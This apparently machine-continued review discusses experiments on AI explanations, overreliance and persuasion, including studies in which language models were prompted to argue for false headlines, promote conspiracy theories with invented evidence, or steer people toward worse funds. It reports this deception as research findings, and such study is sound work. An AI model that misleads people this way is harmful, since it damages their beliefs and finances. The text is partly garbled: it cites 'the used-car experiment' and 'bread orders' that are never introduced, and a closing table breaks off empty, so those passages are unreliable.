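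By 2021 several research groups had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI alone did better than people did, even when they had the AI's help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right in 51.1% of cases, the AI in 87.0%, and people with the AI in 74.6%. With a gap this large, explanations could improve decisions just by making people follow the AI more often.

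Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning. The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far weaker than current ones. It got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law-school questions right. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw explanations, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a law-school question. Each group had about 100 people, who learned after every decision whether they had been right.

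People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this benefit. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

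This comparison is stricter than one against a recommendation alone, because the stated confidence already gave participants some idea of when to be careful. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations added nothing detectable beyond the stated confidence. They did not test whether explanations help people who are not shown a confidence level.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged one, people who saw the explanation were right about 5% more often than people who saw only the AI's confidence. People could judge most of these reviews correctly by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants who noticed the AI's obvious mistakes learned to rely on it less. If so, the explanations helped because participants already knew enough to reject them.

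Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. In a beer review, for example, the screen might highlight the most negative words as well as the most positive ones. People then agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence cases, as intended. But doubting a recommendation helps only if people can then work out the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

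*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the benefits and harms of explanations might cancel out. In the experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of which features had influenced its recommendation. Participants who found the AI more transparent gave up a correct first answer for a wrong recommendation less often. But they also tended to consider the AI more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with accepting more wrong advice.

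The account is plausible, but Matschak and colleagues varied only the explanations. They measured how transparent, competent and responsible participants thought the AI was, so the links between these beliefs and behaviour are correlations. People already inclined to accept advice may also have been more likely to call the AI competent.

### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance often results from a choice about how much effort to make. A person can accept the recommendation, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. People choose according to how much effort each option takes and how much they value a correct answer. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only when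 it makes checking the answer much easier.

They use this idea to reinterpret earlier failures. In Bansal and colleagues' law-school task, reading and judging the argument for an answer took about as much effort as working out the answer. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the AI explained its calorie estimate for a meal by listing the ingredients, and guessing the calories in each ingredient was about as hard as guessing the total. Neither explanation saved effort, so people had little reason to use it.

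A simplified version of the argument shows what it implies. Let p be the AI's accuracy and V the value of a correct answer. Someone who accepts every recommendation can expect to earn p·V per decision, and someone who catches and corrects every mistake earns V. Checking is therefore worth at most

(1 − p)·V

per decision, and it pays only if the effort costs less than that. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases and a reward of 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents. Suppose that solving a hard problem alone costs the equivalent of 30 cents in effort. Without an explanation, people should accept the AI's answer. An explanation that takes 5 cents' worth of effort to check should change their behaviour, but one that takes 25 cents' worth should not. If the problem is so easy that solving it costs only 2 cents, people should engage with it whether or not they get an explanation.

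Vasconcelos and colleagues tested predictions of this kind by asking people which of four exits could be reached from the start of a maze. They simulated the AI, which let them choose which mazes it got wrong, and set its accuracy at 80%. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the exit it recommended. When the recommended exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

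An experiment with 340 people used mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers in the medium mazes than in the small ones. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but not in the small or medium ones. The researchers had expected no effect in the small mazes, where finding the exit was easy anyway, but had expected one in the medium mazes. People who saw the path also solved more of the largest mazes correctly, so they did not simply become more suspicious of the AI.

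The next experiment varied how hard the explanation was to check. New participants got the path in words, such as "left, left, up, right, down", and had to trace it on the maze. In both medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path. The written path worked no better than the recommendation alone. The comparison between the highlighted and written paths is the most useful in the study, because they contained the same information and differed only in how hard they were to check.

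Vasconcelos and colleagues then made mistakes in the largest mazes as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the participants who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but there were only 15 of them. In a further experiment with 114 people, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the formula, the larger reward raised the maximum value of checking from 0.2 cents to 10 cents. A last experiment measured how much money 76 people thought an explanation was worth. They valued it more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

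The cost-benefit account implies that people have less reason to check a more accurate AI, even if its explanations are just as clear. With a 50-cent reward, checking is worth at most 10 cents if the AI is right in 80% of cases, but at most 2.5 cents if it is right in 95%. Checking less may be sensible when all mistakes are equally serious, but not when a rare mistake is very serious. People also don't know an AI's exact accuracy and don't calculate in this way, so the formula can indicate the direction of the change but not its size.

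The mazes suited explanations unusually well, because a path is a complete solution that the user can check by eye, and a path to the wrong exit has to cross a wall. Few real explanations make a wrong answer this easy to spot. A doctor who reads that a mole's uneven border suggests melanoma can check whether the border is uneven, but cannot tell from the explanation whether the mole is cancerous.

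### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested explanations in three experiments with university science and engineering students, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. Two experiments used visual puzzles in which students chose which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. The third used law-school questions like those in Bansal and colleagues' study.

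In the first experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. They could change their answer each time and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After seeing the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In an experiment with students solving puzzles, seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy but didn't change how confident they were. The explanation raised their confidence without making them more accurate. Half of the experiment used answers and written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in early 2025, and the other half used answers and heat maps from DCNet, an image network trained on this type of puzzle. The researchers told students that the AI was right in about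 76% of cases, although Claude had solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles.

The rise in confidence may not be due to the explanations. All students saw an explanation at the last stage, so no group looked at the puzzle and the AI's answer again without one. A third look might have made students more confident by itself. Students' initial confidence also affected whether they took the advice. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 81.8% of cases if they had given their own answer the lowest confidence rating, and in 35.9% if they had given it the highest.

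In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. The AI was right about six of the ten. Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, while those who saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. There was no statistically significant difference between showing the answer alone and adding written explanations, heat maps or stated probabilities, or among those additions.

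Students who saw written explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one among the other seven only 16.2% of the time. Students who instead saw the probability the AI gave to each option followed 75.8% of its correct answers and found the right answer 37.5% of the time when it was wrong.

The experiment was too small to establish whether fluent explanations hide mistakes, although the results point that way. Each group faced only 80 wrong answers in total, so the percentages represent 13 recoveries with written explanations and 30 with probabilities. Cohen and colleagues claimed a "Persuasion Paradox" in the first version of the paper, but dropped the claim in an August 2026 revision after the difference in recovery between the groups fell short of statistical significance (p = .055).

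Another problem, which a larger sample would not have fixed, is that the written explanations came with Claude's answers and the probabilities came with DCNet's. One model's mistakes may have been more tempting than the other's, or easier to correct. The probabilities also showed which option the AI ranked second, which may have given students a good alternative when they doubted the first.

In the third experiment, 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten law-school questions. This time ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, written explanations and probabilities in all groups, and it answered six of the ten questions correctly. One group saw explanations by human experts from Bansal and colleagues' study.

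| What students saw with the AI's answer | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers recovered from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were much more accurate than any other group, and the only group more accurate than the AI itself, which was right 60% of the time. They followed more of its correct answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones. Designers want both effects but rarely get them together. The difference in accuracy is large and clearly significant despite the small groups. The difference in recovery is less certain because the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a copying error.

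In addition, all the evidence about recovery comes from only four questions that ChatGPT-5 got wrong, so one or two explanations with an obvious flaw could account for much of the improvement. Even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

The students might not have beaten a better AI. If they kept following 89.2% of its correct answers and correcting 47.5% of its wrong ones, they would be more accurate than the AI only if it was right less than about 81% of the time. For students who saw the answer alone, the limit would be about 42%. The researchers chose hard questions, including four that ChatGPT-5 got wrong, so its 60% accuracy on them is a poor guide to how often it errs in ordinary use.

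The experts' explanations helped less than the model's, and the reason is unclear. Bansal and colleagues had limited the experts' explanations to two sentences and, for wrong answers, had written the best supporting argument they could. A model that has made a mistake may instead write out the faulty reasoning behind it, which lets a careful reader find the fault. The stated probabilities helped little because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers a very high probability.

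Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit law-school questions because both are in words. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate a verbal description back into shapes and positions, which takes extra effort, much as the written path did in the mazes. But the two tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities, so the experiments can't show which difference mattered.

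### Showing the evidence as well

Another way to make checking easier is to show people the material that the AI used. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*, published in January. They asked 208 people to consider eight claims with advice from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open language model that gave the correct verdict on half of them. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen and had five minutes per claim. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

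All participants saw the verdict and how certain the model was. One group also got an explanation of the verdict. Another group got an explanation of the model's certainty that showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other.

| Explanation | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the model's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

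The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But explanations made participants less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without an explanation). Participants who got an explanation seem to have used it partly as a substitute for the documents, without making detectably better or worse decisions.

Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. Their results are compatible with this, but they can't show that the documents prevented overreliance, because every group had them. Testing that would require groups with explanations but no documents. Participants also used more than a third of the wrong verdicts despite having the documents. Those who chose to do more research had not necessarily noticed a mistake, so the experiment measures caution as well as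 error detection.

Having the documents on the screen probably made people more likely to read them. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in earlier studies that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. But reading the evidence doesn't guarantee that people judge it well. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

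An early trial of the experiment fits the cost-benefit account. The researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a time limit. When the evidence is short and easy to reach, doing the task takes about as much effort as checking the AI, so an explanation adds little.

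### What separates tasks where explanations help

Explanations helped most in the large mazes and the law-school questions, where people could check whether a path crossed a wall or whether an argument followed from the text of the question. In the used-car experiment, GPT-5.1's explanations gave reasons for a price but no new evidence about what the car was worth. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* makes this point, drawing on Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer.

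Bread orders are even harder to check, because the best order can lose money on a day when few customers come, and a bad one can turn out well. Seeing how the algorithm works doesn't tell a participant whether tomorrow's order is right. An explanation can also distract people from the case itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw how a model reached its prediction were less likely to notice its large errors.

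An explanation that people can check does not help if checking it takes too much effort. The written path through the maze was as complete as the highlighted one but did not help. On the law-school questions, however, Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from short expert arguments, while Cohen and colleagues found a large benefit from ChatGPT-5's explanations. The tasks were similar, so the results may differ because the explanations did. The particular questions may also have mattered, as may the comparison, because Bansal and colleagues' participants saw the AI's confidence even without an explanation.

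People also need enough knowledge to recognize a mistake when an explanation reveals it. The readers of book reviews had this knowledge, but the students solving visual puzzles mostly lacked it, and got only a quarter of the puzzles right without help. This limits what explanations can do in the tasks where people most want an AI's help, because they often can't do those tasks well themselves. The large mazes were an exception because following a path is much easier than finding one.

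The evidence that the effort of checking matters is still uneven. Only the maze experiments changed how hard the explanation was to check while keeping the task and the information the same, and their AI made artificial mistakes. The law-school experiment used a real language model and realistic explanations, but it didn't vary the effort of checking. A useful next experiment would give people the same model-written explanation with and without links from each claim to the sentence that supports it. If the cost-benefit account is right, the links should help people reject wrong answers without making them reject more correct ones.

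## Experiments on persuasive wording and design

The experiments described so far mostly compared an explanation with no explanation. Designers can also reword the reasons for a recommendation without changing the recommendation, for example by making the reasons sound more certain or tying them to something the user already likes. The two-route account suggests that such wording can raise compliance, but it could also backfire by provoking reactance.

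### Reasons without content

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, a 1978 paper by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, describes an experiment at a university photocopier. A stranger approached people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason, that the stranger was in a rush, or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour was small or large depending on how many pages the stranger and the other person each had to copy.

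| What the stranger said | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 60% | 24% |
| Request with an empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Request with a real reason | 94% | 42% |

For a small favour, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for a large favour it worked no better than no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that when little is at stake, people respond to the familiar pattern of a request followed by a reason, but they pay attention to the content when agreeing would be a burden. This fits the two-route account.

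The evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Each small-favour group had only about 15 people, so the jump from 60% to 93% was a difference of about five people. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that the content of the reason did affect whether people agreed. They agreed less often when the reason was within the stranger's control, such as not wanting to wait, than when it was not.

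In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended food. One group saw no explanation, one saw a real explanation, and one saw a sentence worded like an explanation that gave no information about how the app had reached its recommendation. The empty explanations produced levels of trust similar to the real ones. But ten people per group are far too few to establish that the two kinds of explanation work equally well, and the experiment measured trust, not whether people followed the recommendations.

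If Langer and colleagues are right about the effect of stakes, empty explanations should sway people most when a bad choice would do little harm, such as when picking a recipe or a film. A doctor deciding whether to operate should be harder to sway with them, unless she has so many cases that she starts to treat each one as a minor decision.

### Getting an item accepted or helping someone choose

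Researchers who study recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or music, have long distinguished persuasive explanations from effective ones. Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff call an explanation persuasive if it convinces users to try or buy an item, and effective if it helps them make good decisions. To measure effectiveness, experimenters ask people to rate an item after reading the explanation and again after trying it. If the explanation was effective, the two ratings should be close. A merely persuasive explanation raises the first rating, and people are disappointed when they try the item.

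The aims of making explanations effective and satisfying users can conflict. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2012), Tintarev and Masthoff reported four studies on films and cameras in which they adapted simple explanations to each user's interests. Contrary to their expectations, this made the explanations less effective, though it sometimes made users more satisfied.

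Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, tested a modern version of such tailoring with 759 people in the United States. Participants picked films they had seen from a list, and GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, recommended others. One group saw no explanations, another saw generic explanations that discussed only the recommended film, and a third saw explanations that linked the film to ones they had already watched, for example by comparing *Interstellar* to *Inception* and *Gladiator*. Participants then rated the text and their willingness to watch the film on seven-point scales.

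| Average rating | No explanation | Generic | Tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Appeal and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Usefulness for deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

Tailored explanations raised willingness to watch by about a quarter of a point, and generic ones lowered it by the same amount, in a test that treated all 2,740 ratings as separate. Many of the ratings came from the same people, and when Feng and colleagues ran a regression that allowed for this, the drop for generic explanations was no longer statistically significant. These results therefore don't establish that a bad explanation can be worse than none. The rise for tailored explanations remained significant for willingness to watch, understanding and trust, but not for usefulness or appeal.

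The style of the generic texts may also have put people off. One of them described *Interstellar* as "a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness", and a 68-year-old participant complained in an interview that some descriptions were over the top. If the jokes caused the result, it is weak evidence about generic explanations in general.

The questionnaire used a version of Tintarev and Masthoff's distinction, asking participants to rate separately whether the text made them want to watch the film and whether it helped them judge how much they would like it. These ratings are opinions, and nobody watched the films, so the experiment can't show whether people who read tailored explanations would have enjoyed their choices more. They might not have, because the model had information only on which films a participant had seen, not which ones they had liked, so someone who hated *Inception* could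 have read that *Interstellar* resembled it.

### Plain, persuasive and extreme explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, May 2026) used tasks that have correct answers, unlike choosing a film. Half of the 320 participants judged whether a person in United States census data earned more than $108,000 a year in today's money. The other half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. The predictions were right in 72% to 76% of the census cases and 67% to 69% of the student cases. After six practice cases, each participant made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each one, and then learned whether they had been right.

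A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The rest also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o, and the researchers varied its tone by changing only the last line of the prompt. The table shows how the explanation changed for a student predicted to pass.

| Explanation | Instruction to GPT-4o | Extract |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Give an explanation | "based on several positive indicators" |
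| Persuasive | Use a persuasive style | "This student is poised for success" |
| Extreme | Use a propaganda and logical fallacies style | "any suggestion otherwise would be a baseless attack" |

In a census case, the extreme version described a woman as wielding her college degree "like a sword of triumph". The three versions were similar in length and difficulty, so differences in their effects should come mainly from tone. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants could answer only once it was complete, which made the text harder to skip.

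Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues registered their predictions that more persuasive wording would lead people to follow the AI more, make fewer correct decisions, and become worse at judging from their own confidence when they were right. None of these predictions held. People followed the AI more often with the plain explanation than with the prediction alone (p = .03). The increase with the persuasive explanation was not statistically significant, and the extreme explanation produced no detectable increase. Accuracy did not differ detectably among the four groups (p = .44), and neither did the relation between confidence and accuracy.

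Adding a plain explanation therefore raised compliance, and making it more persuasive brought no further gain. The three groups with explanations did not differ clearly from one another, so the experiment doesn't establish that extreme wording lowers compliance compared with plain wording. The extreme version also mixed two changes, because the instruction asked for bad arguments as well as forceful ones. If the extreme wording did lower compliance, participants may have noticed the propaganda and resisted it (reactance), or they may simply have found the reasoning weak.

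The researchers then examined why people followed the AI more without becoming more accurate. They had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results need confirming in new data. People who saw the prediction alone followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. In the groups with explanations, compliance with wrong predictions rose as much as compliance with right ones, and in some cases more.

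A small effect on accuracy is still possible. Suppose an explanation raises compliance by five percentage points for right and wrong predictions alike. If the AI is right in 70% of cases, then by the formula given earlier, accuracy rises by 3.5 points from the right predictions and falls by 1.5 from the wrong ones, a net gain of two points. Each explanation condition had 80 people, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on a comparison between two conditions is about three points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain or loss of two points.

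The exploratory results point to other drawbacks of persuasive wording. People took longest to decide after the extreme explanations, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared and they had had time to read it. About 23% of participants who saw either of the two persuasive versions were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw the plain explanation or none, but this difference was not statistically significant.

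GPT-4o was no longer a leading model when the paper came out. Marusich and colleagues gave the same instructions to the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found that the tone of the texts varied in a similar way. They therefore expect similar results with these models, but they did not test the new texts on people.

### Persuading people of something false

In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, the model generated arguments for its own predictions, which were sometimes wrong. A company or a propagandist can also instruct a model to generate arguments for a conclusion that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. Experiments that use such instructions show how well persuasion works when the recommendation is wrong.

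In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from definitely false to definitely true. After each rating, participants saw a verdict from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. About half the verdicts were deceptive. The researchers had prompted GPT-3 to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because" for false statements as well as true ones, then kept the best results.

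The deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than deceptive verdicts without reasons did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. Neither low trust in the AI nor a high score on a test of resisting a tempting first answer reliably protected people, which suggests that careless readers aren't the only ones who fall for bad explanations. But people found an explanation less credible when its reasons would not have supported the verdict even if they were true.

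The comparison with honest explanations calls for some caution. If people already lean towards the truth, an honest explanation has little room to move them and a deceptive one has a lot. For example, someone who rates a true headline at 4.5 out of 5 can move up by only half a point but down by 3.5. The paper's illustrations also mislabel a trivia statement. They present the claim that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and label the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are bright orange. If the experiment used the same labels, participants who accepted the "deceptive" explanation learned something correct. This error would not affect the results for headlines.

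*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes a larger experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was always the better deal. The better fund was not obvious at first sight, and participants earned more for better choices (University of Bayreuth, 2026). Some chose alone, and others had advice from a human or from a chatbot that promoted one of the funds.

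The share of people who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports 3,700 participants and a fall from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken its influence. Human advisers also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

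These figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable such a chatbot must be. If it promotes the better fund with probability p, people gain about 20·p points and lose about 30·(1 − p). These balance when p is 0.6, so a chatbot that promoted the better fund less than about 60% of the time would leave people worse off than if they chose alone. The estimate assumes that people keep trusting a chatbot that is often wrong, which they might not do if they learned the results of their choices.

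*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simple instruction could keep the benefit of persuasion and remove the harm, looking at beliefs instead of purchases. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a language model that argued either for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. Fact-checking classified about 91% of the theories as false, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth.

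The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. Another AI system checked the models' claims against the internet.

| Model | Belief after arguments for the theory | Belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
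|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, GPT-4o could raise or lower belief in a theory by about the same amount. The instruction reduced its ability to raise belief by about two-thirds but barely reduced its ability to lower it.

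In about 15% of the conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for it, often because it turned against the theory once it started listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in these conversations. In the others, the model did argue for the theory, but its effect on belief was only 64% of what it had been. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall drop in the model's effect largely to the conversations in which it failed to promote the theory, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that weaker arguments in the other conversations account for more than half of the drop.

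The instruction did not fully remove the effect, because a model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. A higher share of false claims also didn't make a model more persuasive. When the models promoted a theory, the share of false claims was more than twice as high for Gemini 3 Pro as for Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini raised belief less. Other research suggests that language models persuade mainly through the number of facts they supply.

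Unlike the other new models, GPT-5.2 argued for the theories in only about 21% of the conversations in which the researchers had told it to, and belief fell by 14 points on average. OpenAI's training apparently had much the same effect as the instruction in the third experiment, which GPT-5.2 was not given.

Participants' ratings of the AI gave little sign that it was deceiving them. In the first experiment, people rated GPT-4o's arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for a theory and 3.84 when it argued against one. Those who heard it argue for a theory also found it more collaborative and equally unbiased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. When GPT-4o then corrected its false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level, so an immediate correction could reverse the effect.

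An instruction to be accurate can work only if the model can distinguish true claims from false ones. Models have a great deal of information about popular conspiracy theories, and GPT-4o could avoid false claims about them when instructed to. But if a program mistakes a harmless mole for a melanoma, telling it to be truthful would not stop it from producing a persuasive case for surgery.

### Convincing advice that leaves decisions unchanged

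In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues also measured what people would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing arguments for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, which was not clearly different from no change. These participants had come to believe the theory more but were reluctant to endorse it publicly. The posts were hypothetical, so the experiment doesn't show what people would actually have shared.

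A gap between opinions and actions also appeared in an experiment on advice about money. Maier, Wong and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won (*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, November 2026). Some decided alone, while others first discussed the decision in a text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. After exclusions, the experiment had 572 participants, including the advisers.

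Participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 as much more convincing than the human advisers (5.0 against 3.5 on average) and more trustworthy (5.6 against 4.4 out of 7). It wrote about eight times as many words as the advisers did, gave more facts about the charity and justified its suggestions more often. Yet participants donated an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

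The advisers had no instructions to persuade, and when they named an amount, ChatGPT-5.5 suggested £36.70 on average and the human advisers £35.90. There was therefore little reason for the two groups to end up far apart. ChatGPT-5.5 also endorsed the participant's plan, openly or by implication, in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and almost never challenged it. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave all £97 to the charity in each of 20 attempts, but in conversation it adapted to the person it was talking to.

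People may find advice convincing because it agrees with them, and such advice leaves them with nothing to change. The comparison between ChatGPT-5.5 and no advice also gave only weak evidence of no difference, so an agreeable chatbot could still make people somewhat less generous.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. The researchers told the model to focus on what a donation would achieve. People who talked to the model gave about 15 pence more than people who talked to the canvassers (14.7 percentage points more of their bonus). They also rated the model's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more from it.

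The contrast with Maier and colleagues' result suggests that an instruction to persuade matters more than how convincing an adviser seems. But the experiments also differed in the model, the human advisers and the stakes. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than giving away part of a £97 prize, even one that a person will probably not win. People who have just decided to donate may also rate the arguments highly because they donated. According to the paper, its uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. Similarly, in *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), each additional point of trust in a charity's chatbot was associated with €0.97 more in donations, but generous people may simply be more trusting.

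People can also prefer human advice but follow an AI just as much. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten qualities, including readability and safety. A bank that relied on such ratings alone could wrongly expect customers to ignore its chatbot.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments, run with the psychologist Andreas Kappes, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants first rated their preference for a human or an AI adviser on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). In each of 26 or 32 rounds, they made an investment, received advice from a human or an AI, and then made a final investment, with real money depending on the result.

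People in the first experiment slightly preferred human advisers on average, with a mean preference score of 56.8. But the source of the advice made no detectable difference to how far they moved towards it. The average weight of advice was 0.43, meaning that people moved a little less than halfway towards the advice. Only people with strong preferences gave more weight to their favoured kind of adviser. The second experiment produced the same results.

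*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) also found that AI and human advice had similar effects when people did not know the source. Participants read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, then reported the result of a die roll. Honest reports should average about 3.5. After advice to be dishonest, the average was 4.59 when an AI had written the advice and 4.58 when a person had. After advice to be honest, the averages were 4.00 and 3.92. Participants could not tell AI-written advice from human-written advice, so the result shows that the words themselves had equal influence. Musso's participants knew the source and still followed both kinds of adviser equally.

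AI and human advisers do not always have equal influence. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot influenced people more than human advisers did. A general preference for humans is also a poor guide to what people do with a particular recommendation. In Musso's second experiment, people's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between advisers did.

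## Experiments that vary how much information users get

According to the inverted-U account, people decide better with more information up to a point, then worse as the detail overloads them. Researchers have tested this by varying the number of words, facts or displays. They have measured whether people trust a system, feel they understand it or intend to use it, but few have measured whether people follow its recommendations.

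### A middle amount of information about grades

The advice to give users a middle amount of information comes largely from an experiment on essay grades. Students in an online Coursera course graded one another's essays, and an algorithm combined the grades, correcting for graders who were harsh, generous or careless. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, randomly assigned 103 students to three levels of openness about this process. Some saw only their final grade. Others also read a short account of how the algorithm adjusted grades. The rest saw their final grade, this account, and each grade their peers had given them, with the changes the algorithm had made.

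Students then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The students had also graded their own essays, so it was clear who had expected a better grade. The table gives average trust scores for students whose grade was more than two points below their own estimate, and for the others.

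| What students saw | Graded below expectation | Graded about as expected |
|---|---|---|
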